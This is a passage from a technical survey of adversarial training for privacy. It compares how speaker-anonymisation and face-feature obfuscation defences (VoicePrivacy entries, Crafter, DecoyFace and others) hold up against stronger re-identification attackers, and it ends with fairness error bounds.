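The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate, here 20%. An attacker who guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%, and one who is always right has 0%. The speaker is therefore better hidden when the equal error rate is higher or the identification accuracy is lower.

### A recogniser trained against 251 speakers

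In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) ran both tests on the same encoders. Their speech recogniser is designed for split inference, with a decoder on the server that turns the features into text. They trained it on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The adversary had one output for each of 251 speakers, and a gradient reversal layer connected it to the encoder.

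They first trained the recogniser on 960 hours of speech, then trained the adversary alone so that it was already strong when the reversal began. Next, they ran adversarial training on about 100 hours of speech by the 251 speakers. Finally, they froze the encoder and trained the adversary for five more passes through the data so that it could adapt to the encoder's last changes. The identification score is the adversary's accuracy on two new recordings per speaker.

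For verification, they trained a new attacker on each encoder's features. Each attacker used an x-vector network, a standard design that condenses a recording of any length into one vector. They tested the attackers on 29 enrolled speakers who were not in the training data.

| Features | Word errors | Identification, known speakers | Equal error rate, unknown speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard audio features | – | 93.1% | 5.72% |
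| Encoder, no adversary | 10.9% | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| Encoder, λ = 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| Encoder, λ = 2 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 19.56% |

Ordinary training to transcribe speech had already removed a good deal of information about the speaker. Adversarial training then cut the accuracy of identifying known speakers from 46.3% to 2.5%, but it made unknown speakers easier to verify. It reversed about a fifth of the protection that ordinary training had provided, as measured by the equal error rate, which fell for both women and men.

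The x-vector network's vectors showed the same reversal. Srivastava and colleagues measured how tightly each speaker's recordings clustered, using 20 recordings from each of ten people and a scale where higher means tighter. The score was 0.14 for standard audio features and −0.17 for the encoder without an adversary. With the adversary it rose to −0.05 and −0.09, so the speakers' clusters had partly re-formed.

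The paper gives one result for each weight, and 29 speakers is a small sample, so the size of the decline in privacy is uncertain. It is much clearer that adversarial training did not improve privacy.

Speakers can be easy to verify even when the best possible adversary rarely identifies them. Suppose an encoder removes everything about a voice except which of six equally common types it belongs to. The adversary's best strategy is to name the same person every time it sees a given type, which is right for 6 of the 251 speakers, or 2.4% of the time. But two recordings of the same person always share a type, while recordings of two different people share one only a sixth of the time. An attacker who accepts six out of every seven same-type pairs as the same speaker, and rejects all other pairs, has an equal error rate of about 14%.

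Srivastava and colleagues suggest several explanations for their result: the adversary learned to identify speakers rather than compare voices, its network may have been too small, 251 speakers may have been too few, or the weight may have been wrong. They varied only the weight, and the larger value gave the lower equal error rate. They left the other explanations to future work.

The two tests also used different attackers. The x-vector network learned from about 374,000 recordings, including copies with added noise, whereas the adversary learned from 27,535. Some of the contrast may come from the stronger attacker rather than the change to unknown speakers. Training an x-vector network to identify the 251 known speakers would have helped to separate these two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

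### More speakers and a stronger adversary

Champion (2023), in *Anonymizing Speech*, changed several of these conditions at once. His system outputs speech rather than features. One network extracts what the person said, a second component extracts the pitch, and a synthesiser combines them with the voice of a fixed target speaker.

This hides the speaker only if the linguistic features contain no information about the original voice, but they contained a lot. A verifier given only these features had an equal error rate of 6.7%, compared with 3.7% for standard audio features.

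Champion therefore trained the linguistic encoder against an adversary that learned from 1,417 speakers. The adversary was itself an x-vector network, and its loss function pushed different speakers' vectors apart, which is closer to what verification requires. Training had four steps:

1. Train the recogniser and the adversary separately until both stop improving.
2. Train the encoder with the adversary's gradient reversed.
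3. Freeze the encoder and retrain the adversary and the recogniser's decoder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary can no longer learn to identify speakers.

After two rounds, the adversary's accuracy had fallen from 95.8% to 4.2%, while the recogniser's word errors had risen only from 5.15% to 5.38%.

Champion then synthesised speech from the features and trained a new verifier on the anonymised speech. He tested it on LibriSpeech and on VCTK, another collection of English speech:

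| Speech | Equal error rate, LibriSpeech | Equal error rate, VCTK |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Anonymised, no adversarial training | 8.7% | 10.8% |
| Anonymised, adversarial training | 7.8% | 11.8% |

The equal error rate fell by about one percentage point on one collection and rose by one on the other, so adversarial training made no consistent difference to privacy. The baseline system from a 2022 anonymisation contest protected privacy better on both, with equal error rates of 13.5% and 20.6%. Adversarial training did make the anonymised speech easier to transcribe, reducing the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 6.9% to 5.3%.

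This result weakens two of the explanations for the 2019 failure, since using more than five times as many speakers and a more suitable loss did not help. It doesn't rule them out, because even 1,417 speakers may be too few. Champion also had trouble training the adversary alongside the recogniser, because his way of batching recordings for speech recognition worked badly for speaker recognition.

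Another possible objection is that the synthesiser also received the pitch, which can reveal a speaker on its own. But when Champion disguised the pitch in the contest's baseline system, privacy did not improve, so he attributes most of that system's leakage to the linguistic features.

Champion suspects that the encoder learned to add noise that defeats one particular adversary without removing the information about the speaker. He suggests training against several adversaries with different designs, but this could interfere with learning the main task. In Elazar and Goldberg's work on tweets, five adversaries reduced the leak but nearly prevented the encoder from learning it.

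### How much the attacker knows

Speech researchers have run a series of anonymisation contests, called VoicePrivacy, since 2020. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe the rules and the results of the 2024 round. Entrants build systems that replace the voice in a recording while keeping the words and, from 2024, the emotion. The organisers measure privacy by the equal error rate of an attacker. The first contest used three attackers with increasing knowledge:

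- The ignorant attacker is unaware of the anonymisation and compares the altered recording with ordinary recordings of the suspect.
- The lazy-informed attacker passes the suspect's recordings through the same anonymiser, but uses a verifier trained on ordinary speech.
- The semi-informed attacker also retrains the verifier on anonymised speech.

Since 2022, the contests have ranked systems by the semi-informed attacker alone. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, compared their own system for anonymising live speech with earlier ones, and the results depend heavily on which attacker one chooses:

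| System | Equal error rate, lazy-informed | Equal error rate, semi-informed |
|---|---|---|
| TVTSyn | 47.55% | 14.57% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon | 47.19% | 15.92% |
| DarkStream | 47.26% | 21.83% |
| LiveAnon | 48.75% | 32.28% |

All four systems look nearly perfect and almost identical against the lazy-informed attacker, but retraining the verifier reveals large leaks and large differences between them. The paper also tests whether speakers can be identified from the features that LiveAnon and Stream-Voice-Anon use to represent speech content. A logistic regression identified the correct speaker out of 40 in 28.75% of cases for LiveAnon and 32.50% for Stream-Voice-Anon. This small gap does not predict the twofold difference in the two systems' equal error rates, though the identification test used internal features and the verifier used the finished speech.

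Few contest systems have relied on a speaker adversary. *Speaker De-identification System using Autoencoders and Adversarial Training* (2020) added one to the first contest's baseline and applied it to the vector that represents the speaker's voice. Its results were similar to the baseline's overall, but better when the attacker also trained on anonymised speech. This is modest evidence for using adversarial training on a component that the system would have altered anyway.

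In 2024, 13 teams submitted 36 systems. Tomashenko and colleagues describe only one of them, T17 from Nankai University, as using gradient reversal. T17 applied it to prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. T17 raised the average equal error rate from 4.6% on original speech to 27.2%, while six other systems reached at least 40%.

T17's protection was also uneven. The equal error rate was 34.1% for women and 20.3% for men, although it had been 41.4% for men on the development recordings. T17 replaced the speaker's voice as well, and the results include no version without gradient reversal, so they don't show how much the adversary contributed.

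### Better attackers against the same systems

A semi-informed attacker can still be weak. The standard attacker in the 2024 contest used a fixed network with untuned settings and was trained only on LibriSpeech. The organisers therefore held a contest for attackers, and *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) sets out its rules. Teams could use any openly available data and models, as long as they declared them in advance.

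Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* that eleven teams attacked three baseline systems and four of the strongest entries from 2024. The best attackers lowered the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%. The most successful team, which had the best attack on six of the seven systems, took a speaker-recognition network trained by others and adapted it to each system's anonymised speech.

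The best anonymisers still had equal error rates above 25%, so they kept some protection. (The 2026 paper on the third contest says in its conclusion that the four entries fell below 20%, but its own discussion section puts them above that level.)

None of the descriptions of the seven systems mentions an adversary trained on speaker identity, so this contest did not test gradient reversal. It is still relevant to the earlier experiments, because even an attacker retrained on anonymised speech had missed much of the leak. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) also found published work that overstated privacy, by 74% in the worst case. Training the verifier on mismatched data, for example, can make an anonymiser look better than it is.

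The 2026 contest adopted a stronger attacker, which Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues describe in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. It starts from WavLM, a network that has already learned from 94,000 hours of speech. The organisers trained it further on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices, and it then learns from speech that the system under attack has anonymised. They tested it on four baselines from the previous round:

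| Baseline | Equal error rate, 2024 | Equal error rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B2, shifts the resonances of the voice | 4.52% | 4.71% |
| B3, transcribes the sounds and resynthesises them | 27.32% | 16.85% |
| B4, neural audio codec | 30.27% | 14.33% |
| B5, quantised linguistic features | 34.34% | 21.28% |

B4 hid speakers better than B3 in 2024, but B3 now does better. The new attacker accounts for only part of the decline, because the 2026 test also includes pairs of one woman and one man, who are easier to tell apart if the anonymiser leaves the speaker's sex audible. LiveAnon's equal error rate also fell, from 32.28% under the 2024 rules to 17.99% under the new ones.

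The 2026 contest also has a multilingual track. One of its baselines transcribes the speech and synthesises new speech from the text, without using the original pitch or timing. The attacker's equal error rate against this baseline was between 45% and 48% in French, Spanish and German, but only 22.69% in English. WavLM was trained mainly on English, so the attacker may be weaker in the other languages.

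### What the equal error rate leaves out

The equal error rate summarises performance across all pairs at a single threshold, so it can hide the fact that some people are fully exposed. Suppose an anonymiser fails completely on half of all recordings, so that their true matches score higher than any false match, and works perfectly on the other half, where the scores are random. At the threshold where a third of false matches pass, the attacker also misses a third of true ones. The equal error rate is therefore 33%, which is a good result by the standards of these contests. Yet by raising the threshold, the attacker can identify half of the recordings with no false alarms.

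T8-5, one of the 2024 entries, chose at random for each recording between a system that transcribes and resynthesises speech and a simpler voice converter. Used alone, the first had an equal error rate of 49.5% and the second 6.9%. The mixture scored 41.3% against the standard attacker, but a speaker whose recording went through the simpler converter may have had much less protection.

*VoxGuard* (2025) recommends measuring how many true matches an attacker finds while keeping false alarms very rare, and concludes that the equal error rate substantially understates leakage. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) measures how much a recording's similarity ranking reveals about the speaker, both on average and in the worst case. In systems from the 2024 contest, this measure revealed leaks that the equal error rate had missed.

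Speech anonymised to hide the speaker's identity can still reveal their gender and accent. In *VoxGuard*'s experiments, simple attacks recovered both almost perfectly.

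## How defender and attacker escalate

Stronger attackers lowered the measured protection of several voice anonymisers between 2024 and 2026, even though the anonymisers had not changed. Defenders can prepare for this by training against stronger adversaries, and attackers can respond by training further after the release. Research on home cameras and face photographs covers several rounds of this exchange.

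### One classifier must work, every attacker must fail

A smart home camera often sends its video to a server that recognises what people are doing but doesn't need to know who they are. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder that could run on the camera. It turns each frame into a feature map of the same size, which the server can process much like ordinary video. The encoder has 1.3 million weights, while the server's action classifier has over 70 million.

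The service works as long as one classifier can recognise the actions. Privacy is more demanding, because every possible attacker has to fail. The objective therefore contains a maximum over the whole family P of possible attackers:

min over E, C: [ L_task + γ · max over A in P: (−L_adv) ]

The weight γ plays the role of λ, and the inner maximum selects the attacker with the lowest loss. Wu and colleagues call this the "∀ challenge", after the mathematical symbol for "for all". Nobody can search all of P, and if training uses a single network instead, the encoder may learn to defeat only that network.

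### Restarts and the most confident adversary

Wu and colleagues periodically reset the adversary to new random weights. They hold the encoder and task classifier fixed until the adversary has learned to recognise people from the current features, then resume adversarial training. If the encoder had only learned to exploit the old adversary's weaknesses, that may not work against the new one.

They also train several adversaries at once. All of them keep learning, but the encoder is updated only against the most confident one, whose predictions have the lowest entropy. Averaging over the adversaries would be less strict. With 13 possible identities, the maximum entropy is 2.56. If seven adversaries have an entropy of 2.5 and the eighth has 0.1, the average is 2.2, which looks safe even though the eighth adversary's predictions are almost certain.

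The encoder raises the adversary's entropy instead of its loss, as in Roy and Boddeti's method, because raising the loss made training numerically unstable. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, give the full procedure, with these settings for their first experiment:

```
repeat 800 times:
    every 100th time: give all M adversaries new random weights
    find the adversary whose predictions have the lowest entropy, H
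    change E to lower L_task − γ · H
    while action accuracy on validation clips is 85% or less:
        change E and C to lower L_task
    for each of the M adversaries:
        while its accuracy on training clips is 99% or less:
            change it to lower L_adv
```

The 99% threshold keeps the adversaries from falling far behind the encoder. But it applies to training clips, which a large network can memorise, so an adversary may pass it without learning what identifies the same people in new clips.

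### Ten attackers that the encoder never met

To test a finished encoder, Wu and colleagues froze it and trained ten new attackers on its output. Each used a different design from one of three families of image classifier, and none had been used as an adversary during the encoder's training. The privacy score is the accuracy of the best attacker.

The first experiment used the SBU dataset, in which 13 pairs of actors perform eight actions, such as pushing. The attackers had to identify the pair. Always guessing the most common pair would be right about 10% of the time.

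| Training | Accuracy on actions | Best attacker's accuracy on actors |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| Gradient reversal | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Entropy, one adversary | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| Entropy, eight adversaries | 80.8% | 67.2% |
| Entropy, one adversary, restarts | 81.7% | 60.5% |
| Entropy, eight adversaries, restarts | 82.2% | 47.7% |

Restarting a single adversary helped more than adding seven others, and doing both roughly halved the attacker's accuracy. The attacker was still about five times as accurate as a blind guess. The attackers probably relied partly on clothing, since each actor wore distinctive clothes. Covering the faces with black boxes left the attackers' accuracy at 98.9%. Covering whole bodies reduced it to 21.4%, but accuracy on actions also fell, to 24.6%.

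More adversaries did not steadily improve protection. The 2018 paper reports all ten attackers for as many as 18 adversaries, always with restarts in this table:

| Training adversaries | Best attacker | Second-best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 45.3% |
| 12 | 57.8% | 45.2% |
| 16 | 42.5% | 42.2% |
| 18 | 50.6% | 47.1% |

The paper's text gives 41.8% for 18 adversaries, but that is the score of one particular attacker, and three others did better.

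When the encoder was trained with 12 adversaries, nine of the ten attackers scored 45.2% or less, but the tenth scored 57.8%. If Wu and colleagues had left out the tenth, the encoder would have looked much safer. The best attackers against encoders trained with 10, 12 and 18 adversaries were all ResNets, whereas the training adversaries were all MobileNets. The encoders may have become specialised against MobileNets, but with only one figure per setting, the pattern could also be chance.

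The gains were smaller on UCF101, a more varied collection of YouTube clips, where the researchers tried to hide seven attributes such as semi-nudity and occupation. No dataset labelled both actions and privacy attributes, so they trained the action classifier on the clips and the adversaries on a separate collection of photographs. They measured the attacker's success by mean average precision, which is higher when the attacker ranks images with an attribute above images without it. This score fell from 45.5% without a defence to 40.7% with one adversary and 34.5% with eight adversaries and restarts.

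On a third dataset, HMDB51, restarts and extra adversaries made no difference. The attackers' score fell from 77.3% to 70.1% both with a single adversary and with eight adversaries and restarts. The dataset's labels record only whether an attribute such as gender is recognisable, not which gender the person is.

Forty volunteers identified 99% of the private attributes present in raw HMDB51 videos, but only 25% in processed videos. The attacking software's score fell by just seven points, so people being unable to recognise something in a processed video is weak evidence that a network can't.

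### Adding noise to the features

A defender can also make the features themselves less precise. In *Noisy Adversarial Representation Learning for Effective and Efficient Image Obfuscation* (2023), Jeong, Cho and colleagues split ResNet-18, a standard image network, between a phone and a server. The phone adds random noise to every feature before sending it:

z = E(x) + η,  where η has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

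Adversarial training includes the same kind of noise, so the encoder and task classifier can adapt to it. The encoder can make the features the task needs large enough to stand out from the noise, while the adversarial loss discourages it from doing the same for the sensitive attribute.

Suppose a single feature is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the two groups are equally large. Without noise, the feature reveals gender every time. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4, the best possible attacker guesses "woman" whenever the feature is positive and is right only 59.9% of the time. A bigger network or more labelled examples cannot improve on this.

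Jeong and colleagues trained a separate attacker on each finished encoder. In these results the phone ran the first three of the network's four main blocks:

| Dataset | Task | Sensitive attribute | Attacker, no noise | Attacker, noise | Task, no noise | Task, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Gender | Race | 45.22% | 19.47% | 89.55% | 89.08% |
| CelebA | Smiling | Gender | 94.54% | 57.77% | 93.38% | 93.07% |
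| CIFAR-10 | Living or not | One of ten classes | 69.34% | 21.71% | 97.64% | 96.92% |

Noise greatly reduced the leak and had little effect on the task. FairFace sorts faces into seven racial groups, so always guessing the largest group would be right at least 14% of the time. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. Anyone who knows whether an object is living can guess a class from the right group and be correct 20% of the time, so 21.71% is close to the lowest figure that a useful encoder could reach.

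The result depends on the network. With VGG11, an older design, noise only lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 63.40% to 42.11%. Jeong and colleagues also tested DeepObfuscator, a defence that Li and colleagues had built for tasks run on a phone, such as detecting black hair. The original code was not public, so Jeong and colleagues wrote their own version. Their attacker identified gender from the features it produced 97.63% of the time, compared with 98.14% for a network trained on the original photos.

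Fresh noise protects less if the phone sends the same photo repeatedly, because the attacker can average the releases. In the one-feature example, averaging 25 releases reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.8 and raises the attacker's accuracy from 59.9% to 89.4%. Averaging 100 releases raises it to 99.4%. Reusing the first noisy vector whenever the same photo comes up would prevent this. Jeong and colleagues' main experiments do not include an averaging attack.

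### Training the attacker after release

In *Crafter*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) describe the contest between defender and attacker as a "seemingly endless tit-for-tat". They argue that the attacker could almost always win, because the released defence is fixed and known.

Their attacker wants to reconstruct the face of an unknown person. The attacker has no photos of that person but can collect any number of other faces from the internet. A black-box attacker uses these faces to train a decoder that reconstructs photos from features. A white-box attacker also has the encoder's weights. This attacker uses a face generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic faces, and searches its output for a face whose features match the victim's.

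Wang and colleagues define a game-based defence as a search for a pair of strategies, x₁* for the defender and x₂* for the attacker:

x₁* = argmin over x₁: [ L_privacy(x₁, x₂*) + β · L_utility(x₁) ]

x₂* = argmin over x₂: L_attacker(x₁*, x₂)

Each strategy must be the best answer to the other. In the three defences below, the strategies are networks, and the privacy loss is the attacker's loss with a minus sign:

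| Defence | What the defender trains | Simulated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Learning | Encoder and task classifier | Decoder that reconstructs the photo |
| Disco | Encoder, task classifier and a filter that switches off some feature channels | Decoder that reconstructs the photo |
| TIPRDC | Encoder | Classifier that predicts the private attribute |

In practice, training stops at some pair of networks, and the defender reports success if the simulated attacker does badly. Wang and colleagues object that this attacker may not be the worst case. A real attacker can keep the defender's network fixed and continue lowering L_attacker, and each improvement leaves less privacy than the defender reported.

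The weakness is that training may stop before it reaches a pair that satisfies both equations. The definition is not at fault, because with such a pair, an attacker would gain nothing by training the same kind of network further on the same data.

### What continued training recovered

Wang and colleagues tested the three defences by training the black-box decoder further on pairs of photos and protected features. They then checked whether a face-recognition network, trained on other photos of the same people, could identify the reconstructed faces.

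On LFW, a collection of face photographs, the network at first identified nobody from features protected by Disco. Once the decoder had trained further, the network identified 47%, 60% and 63% of the faces at three settings of the defence. A black-box attacker identified 92.97% from unprotected features, so the extra training recovered roughly half to two thirds of that accuracy, although the protected features had not changed.

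On both LFW and CelebA, the identification rate under Adversarial Learning began well below the rate under Wang and colleagues' own defence and ended well above it. Even without the extra training, a white-box attacker still identified about 30% of people on CelebA, although the defence had lowered the average AUROC on facial attributes by 0.20.

TIPRDC did not protect identity. At every setting on CelebA, an attacker identified more than 40% of people, a higher share than with unprotected features. Further training raised the attacker's accuracy by more than 15% over 70 passes through the data. The server's task isn't known in advance, so TIPRDC is designed to preserve as much information about the photo as possible. That conflicts with hiding identity, because identity depends on a face's whole appearance.

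These comparisons put two of the defences at a disadvantage, because Disco and TIPRDC were built to hide attributes such as gender and Wang and colleagues tested them on hiding identity. On CelebA, Disco hid identity only by making the features almost useless for the server's tasks (AUROC of about 0.55). The results therefore don't show how well either method hides gender from an attacker who keeps training, but they do show that a defence that holds a decoder's score to zero can stop doing so once the decoder is trained on the protected features.

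### Steering reconstructions towards an average face

The older defences try to make a reconstruction as unlike the real face as possible. Crafter instead tries to make it look like an average face, meaning a realistic face from the generator that belongs to nobody in particular. It leaves the encoder and the server's models unchanged and adjusts the features of each batch of photos before the user sends them:

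1. Compute the ordinary features E(X) and use them as the starting point for the protected features F.
2. Simulate a white-box attacker who finds the generated faces whose features are closest to F.
3. Train a discriminator, a network that tries to tell these reconstructions from random generated faces.
4. Change F so that the two sets of faces are harder to tell apart, while keeping F close to E(X).
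5. Return to step 2 until F stops changing, then send it.

The objective is:

min over F: [ EMD(G(z\*(F)), G(z_r)) + β · ‖F − E(X)‖ ]

where z\*(F) = argmin over z: ‖F − E(G(z))‖

G is the generator, z is the list of numbers that determines a generated face, and z_r is a randomly chosen z. EMD is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the items of one collection must move to turn it into another. It is small when the attacker's reconstructions, taken together, look like a random sample of generated faces. A larger β keeps the features closer to the originals, which helps the server but weakens privacy. Since the second term doesn't depend on any particular task, the server can use the features for tasks nobody had planned.

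The difficult step is working out how a change in F affects the reconstruction, because z\* is itself the result of a search. Wang and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which gives the answer from second derivatives of the search's loss L:

dz\*/dF = −(∂²L/∂z²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂z∂F

For example, if the encoder and generator together turn a single number z into 2z, and the loss is (F − 2z)², the loss is smallest at z = F/2. The second derivatives are 8 and −4, so the formula gives 4/8 = 0.5, which matches the derivative of F/2. For real networks, computing the inverse exactly would take too long, so Crafter approximates it with a series of 150 terms.

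A simpler version avoids this calculation by choosing z directly and sending the features of the generated face. It reduced white-box identification on CelebA to 5.7%, but the average AUROC on the server's tasks fell to 0.72.

### Why more training might not help

An attacker can send other people's photos through Crafter and try to train an attack model on the resulting features. Reconstructions from those features look like random faces. According to Wang and colleagues, the model therefore learns to match real faces with unrelated ones, which only damages it. They compare the protected features to poisoned training data.

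The argument relies on each reconstruction being independent of the person in the photo, but the loss only requires the whole collection to have the right distribution. Suppose four users have the same number of photos, and the generator produces four faces equally often. If Ana's features always lead to face 1, Ben's to face 2, Carla's to face 3 and Dev's to face 4, the distributions match and the EMD is zero. Yet anyone who knows the mapping can identify all four users. This resembles the one-to-one identity swaps that Klein and Nabi designed focal entropy to prevent. If the mapping follows a regular pattern, an attacker may be able to learn it from other people's photos.

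Crafter's random draws make a fixed mapping less likely, but the protected features have to stay close to the originals, so they probably keep some information about the face. Experiments are needed to test whether an attacker can use that information.

The paper's theoretical guarantee only covers how well Crafter solves its own optimisation problem. Wang and colleagues define a system as having ε-perceptual inversion indistinguishability if the EMD between reconstructions of private and public faces is at most ε. They prove that, with high probability, Crafter's ε is within a certain distance of the lowest one achievable with the same change to the features. This doesn't limit what an attacker can learn, since the four users in the example would have an ε of zero.

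### How Crafter held up

On CelebA, a white-box attacker identified 49.22% of people from unprotected features and 8.59% from features protected by Crafter at β = 1. This protection lowered the average AUROC over 40 facial attributes by 0.05. When the server instead used the features to train a new model, Crafter lowered the identification rate from 43% to 10% and the AUROC by only 0.02.

Training the attacker for longer, up to 200 passes for the black-box attacker and 400 for the white-box one, left identification level or slightly lower. Switching to a different generator from the one in Crafter's simulation changed the attackers' success by no more than three percentage points. The attacker with StyleGAN, a more advanced generator, identified nobody on CelebA.

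Averaging was more effective. Crafter's random draws change the features a little differently each time, so an attacker who receives the same batch repeatedly can average out some of the changes. Wang and colleagues submitted a batch of 64 photos five times:

| β | One release | Average of five | Average of five, shuffled batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.98% | 10.16% | 0% |
| 1 | 8.59% | 20.31% | 0% |
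| 2 | 13.02% | 26.56% | 0.52% |

When the attacker averaged features, identification more than doubled at β = 1. Crafter counters this by shuffling the photos within each batch, so the attacker averages the features of different people. For batches of only a few photos, Crafter stores the first set of features and reuses it.

Shuffling leaves some of the leak despite the zeros in the last column, because an attacker can skip the averaging, attack a single release and identify 8.59% of people. An attacker might also group the features by photo before averaging them. Protected features stay close to the originals, so several versions of the same photo may be closer to each other than to those of other people. Wang and colleagues did not test this attack, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks may defeat Crafter in future.

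Crafter is also more vulnerable if some original features leak together with people's names. An attacker who trained a classifier on the leaked features identified 17.97% of people from other, protected photos. This is twice the usual rate, which suggests that the protected features retain information that the simulated attacker misses.

In one test, 35 volunteers viewed reconstructed LFW faces and chose from five answers for each, one of which was "none of the above". They chose correctly 91 times out of 350, or 26%, while guessing would average 20%. Wang and colleagues describe the result as close to random. However, if the answers were independent, guessing would rarely give more than about 24%, so the reconstructions may still faintly resemble the original faces.

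Disco and Adversarial Learning did better than Crafter against black-box attackers who did not adapt, but Crafter did better when the attackers trained further. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each defence by the most successful attack, and call protection that holds only against weaker attacks "false security".

Crafter's main practical obstacle is speed. It took 27 to 54 seconds per LFW photo on a powerful graphics card, while the encoder in the hair-colour system took about a tenth of a second on a phone. Crafter is slower because it runs a long computation for every batch of photos, whereas an adversarially trained encoder needs one only once, before release.

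### A believable wrong face

In *DecoyFace*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) describe newer attacks on face defences that use image generators to make reconstructions sharper and more realistic. They also argue that a visibly distorted reconstruction reveals the defence to the attacker and encourages a stronger attack. Their system therefore leads the attacker to reconstruct a believable picture of the wrong person.

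Here the server's task is face recognition, so the features must still allow the server to identify the user. DecoyFace uses a trained decoder to find the directions in the features that affect a reconstructed image most. It then builds the protected features in three steps:

1. Replace the part of the features that lies along these directions with the corresponding part from a decoy person's photo.
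2. Divide the rest into 16 groups, keep three groups from the user and fill the other 13 with features from other people.
3. Multiply everything by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8.

The server can identify the directions that contain the decoy, and it removes them. It then rescales the remainder and passes it to a recognition network trained on such features. On LFW, this network was 99.77% accurate at determining whether two photos showed the same person.

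Ren and colleagues compared DecoyFace with seven earlier defences. The table shows four of them, and the identification rates count only reconstructions in which a detector found a face:

| Defence | U-Net: faces found | U-Net: true person identified | Flow matching: faces found | Flow matching: true person identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFace | 99.83% | 100% | 99.91% | 100% |
| FracFace | 60.16% | 95.96% | 89.15% | 59.46% |
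| MinusFace | 87.02% | 83.61% | 78.03% | 38.28% |
| FaceObfuscator | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| DecoyFace | 99.88% | 2.93% | 99.78% | 0.74% |

U-Net is an established type of image network, and flow matching is a more recent way of generating images. Against FracFace, the flow-matching attacker produced a recognisable face more often than the U-Net attacker did, but it was less often the right person's face. Across all photos, the flow-matching attacker identified 53% of people, compared with 58% for the U-Net. An evaluation needs both kinds of attacker because a more realistic picture can be less accurate.

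FaceObfuscator prevented both attackers from producing any face. By the usual standard of privacy, it did at least as well as DecoyFace. DecoyFace's advantages are that it conceals the defence and allows somewhat more accurate recognition. Ren and colleagues had to write their own versions of AdvFace, FracFace and FaceObfuscator, so the original systems might perform differently. They did not test Crafter.

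Concealment is a weak basis for a privacy claim, because an attacker who knows the method will not trust a plausible face. DecoyFace also can't remove identity from the features, since the server relies on that information. An attacker who could imitate the server's processing might therefore recognise the user without reconstructing a face. DecoyFace makes the user's appearance harder to recover, but it doesn't make the user anonymous.

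### When the race would stop

The accuracy of any attack on an encoder is a lower bound on the accuracy of the best possible attacker. For an encoder trained against 12 adversaries, nine of Wu and colleagues' attackers together set this bound at 45.2%, and the tenth raised it to 57.8%. An eleventh could raise it again, so no number of failed attacks can rule out a stronger one.

The escalation would end for a given encoder if someone proved an upper bound on a(E) that users would accept. The bound would have to hold for every kind of network, any number of labelled examples, and all the releases that an attacker can combine.

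The earlier example of a single noisy feature meets this standard. No attacker can identify gender from one release more than 59.9% of the time, and if the phone always reuses the same noisy vector for a photo, repeated requests for that photo reveal nothing new. The bound depends on knowing that the feature is never larger than 1. If the encoder doubled it to 2 with the same noise, the best attacker's accuracy would rise to 69.1%. Jeong and colleagues fix the amount of noise but describe no limit on the size of the features, so their results show how well particular attackers performed but don't bound how well any attacker could perform.

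Without a bound on how much an attacker can recover, someone can always try a stronger attack on features that users have already sent. Developers can replace a weak encoder, but the new one protects only features sent afterwards.

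## Limits that hold for every encoder

If the distribution of hair colour differs between men and women, no encoder can preserve everyone's hair colour and also hide gender completely. This limit follows from the data alone, so it holds for any network, loss function or amount of computation. Better training can still remove other traces of gender that an adversary missed.

### Different base rates force mistakes

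The base rate of a label is the share of a group that has it. In the earlier example, 70% of one group and 30% of the other have black hair. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier's answers are independent of the group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The proof takes a few lines. Independence means that the classifier answers "black hair" for the same share r of each group. In a group where the true share is p, at least |p − r| of the answers must be wrong, because each wrong answer changes the share of "black hair" answers by only one person. Therefore:

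Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The last step holds because going from p₀ to p₁ by way of r is never shorter than going directly.

With base rates of 70% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must thus sum to at least 0.4, so the average error is at least 20% if the groups are equally large. An encoder can reach this minimum by misreporting hair colour for a fifth of each group, so that half of each group appears to have black hair. This requires the encoder to detect group membership. An encoder that could detect only hair colour would have to output features unrelated to hair to remove the group information, and the average error would be 50%.

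When the groups differ in size, a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in the smaller group. Suppose the group with the 70% base rate makes up 90% of users, and the classifier predicts "black hair" for 70% of each group. It can then be right about everyone in the large group and wrong about 40% of the small one, which gives an overall error rate of 4%.

### Trading leakage for accuracy

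Most encoders leak a little, and the bound loosens accordingly. Let Adv be the best attacker's advantage, meaning the largest possible difference between the two groups in how often an attacker assigns people to the first group. Zhao and Gordon's result then becomes:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − Adv

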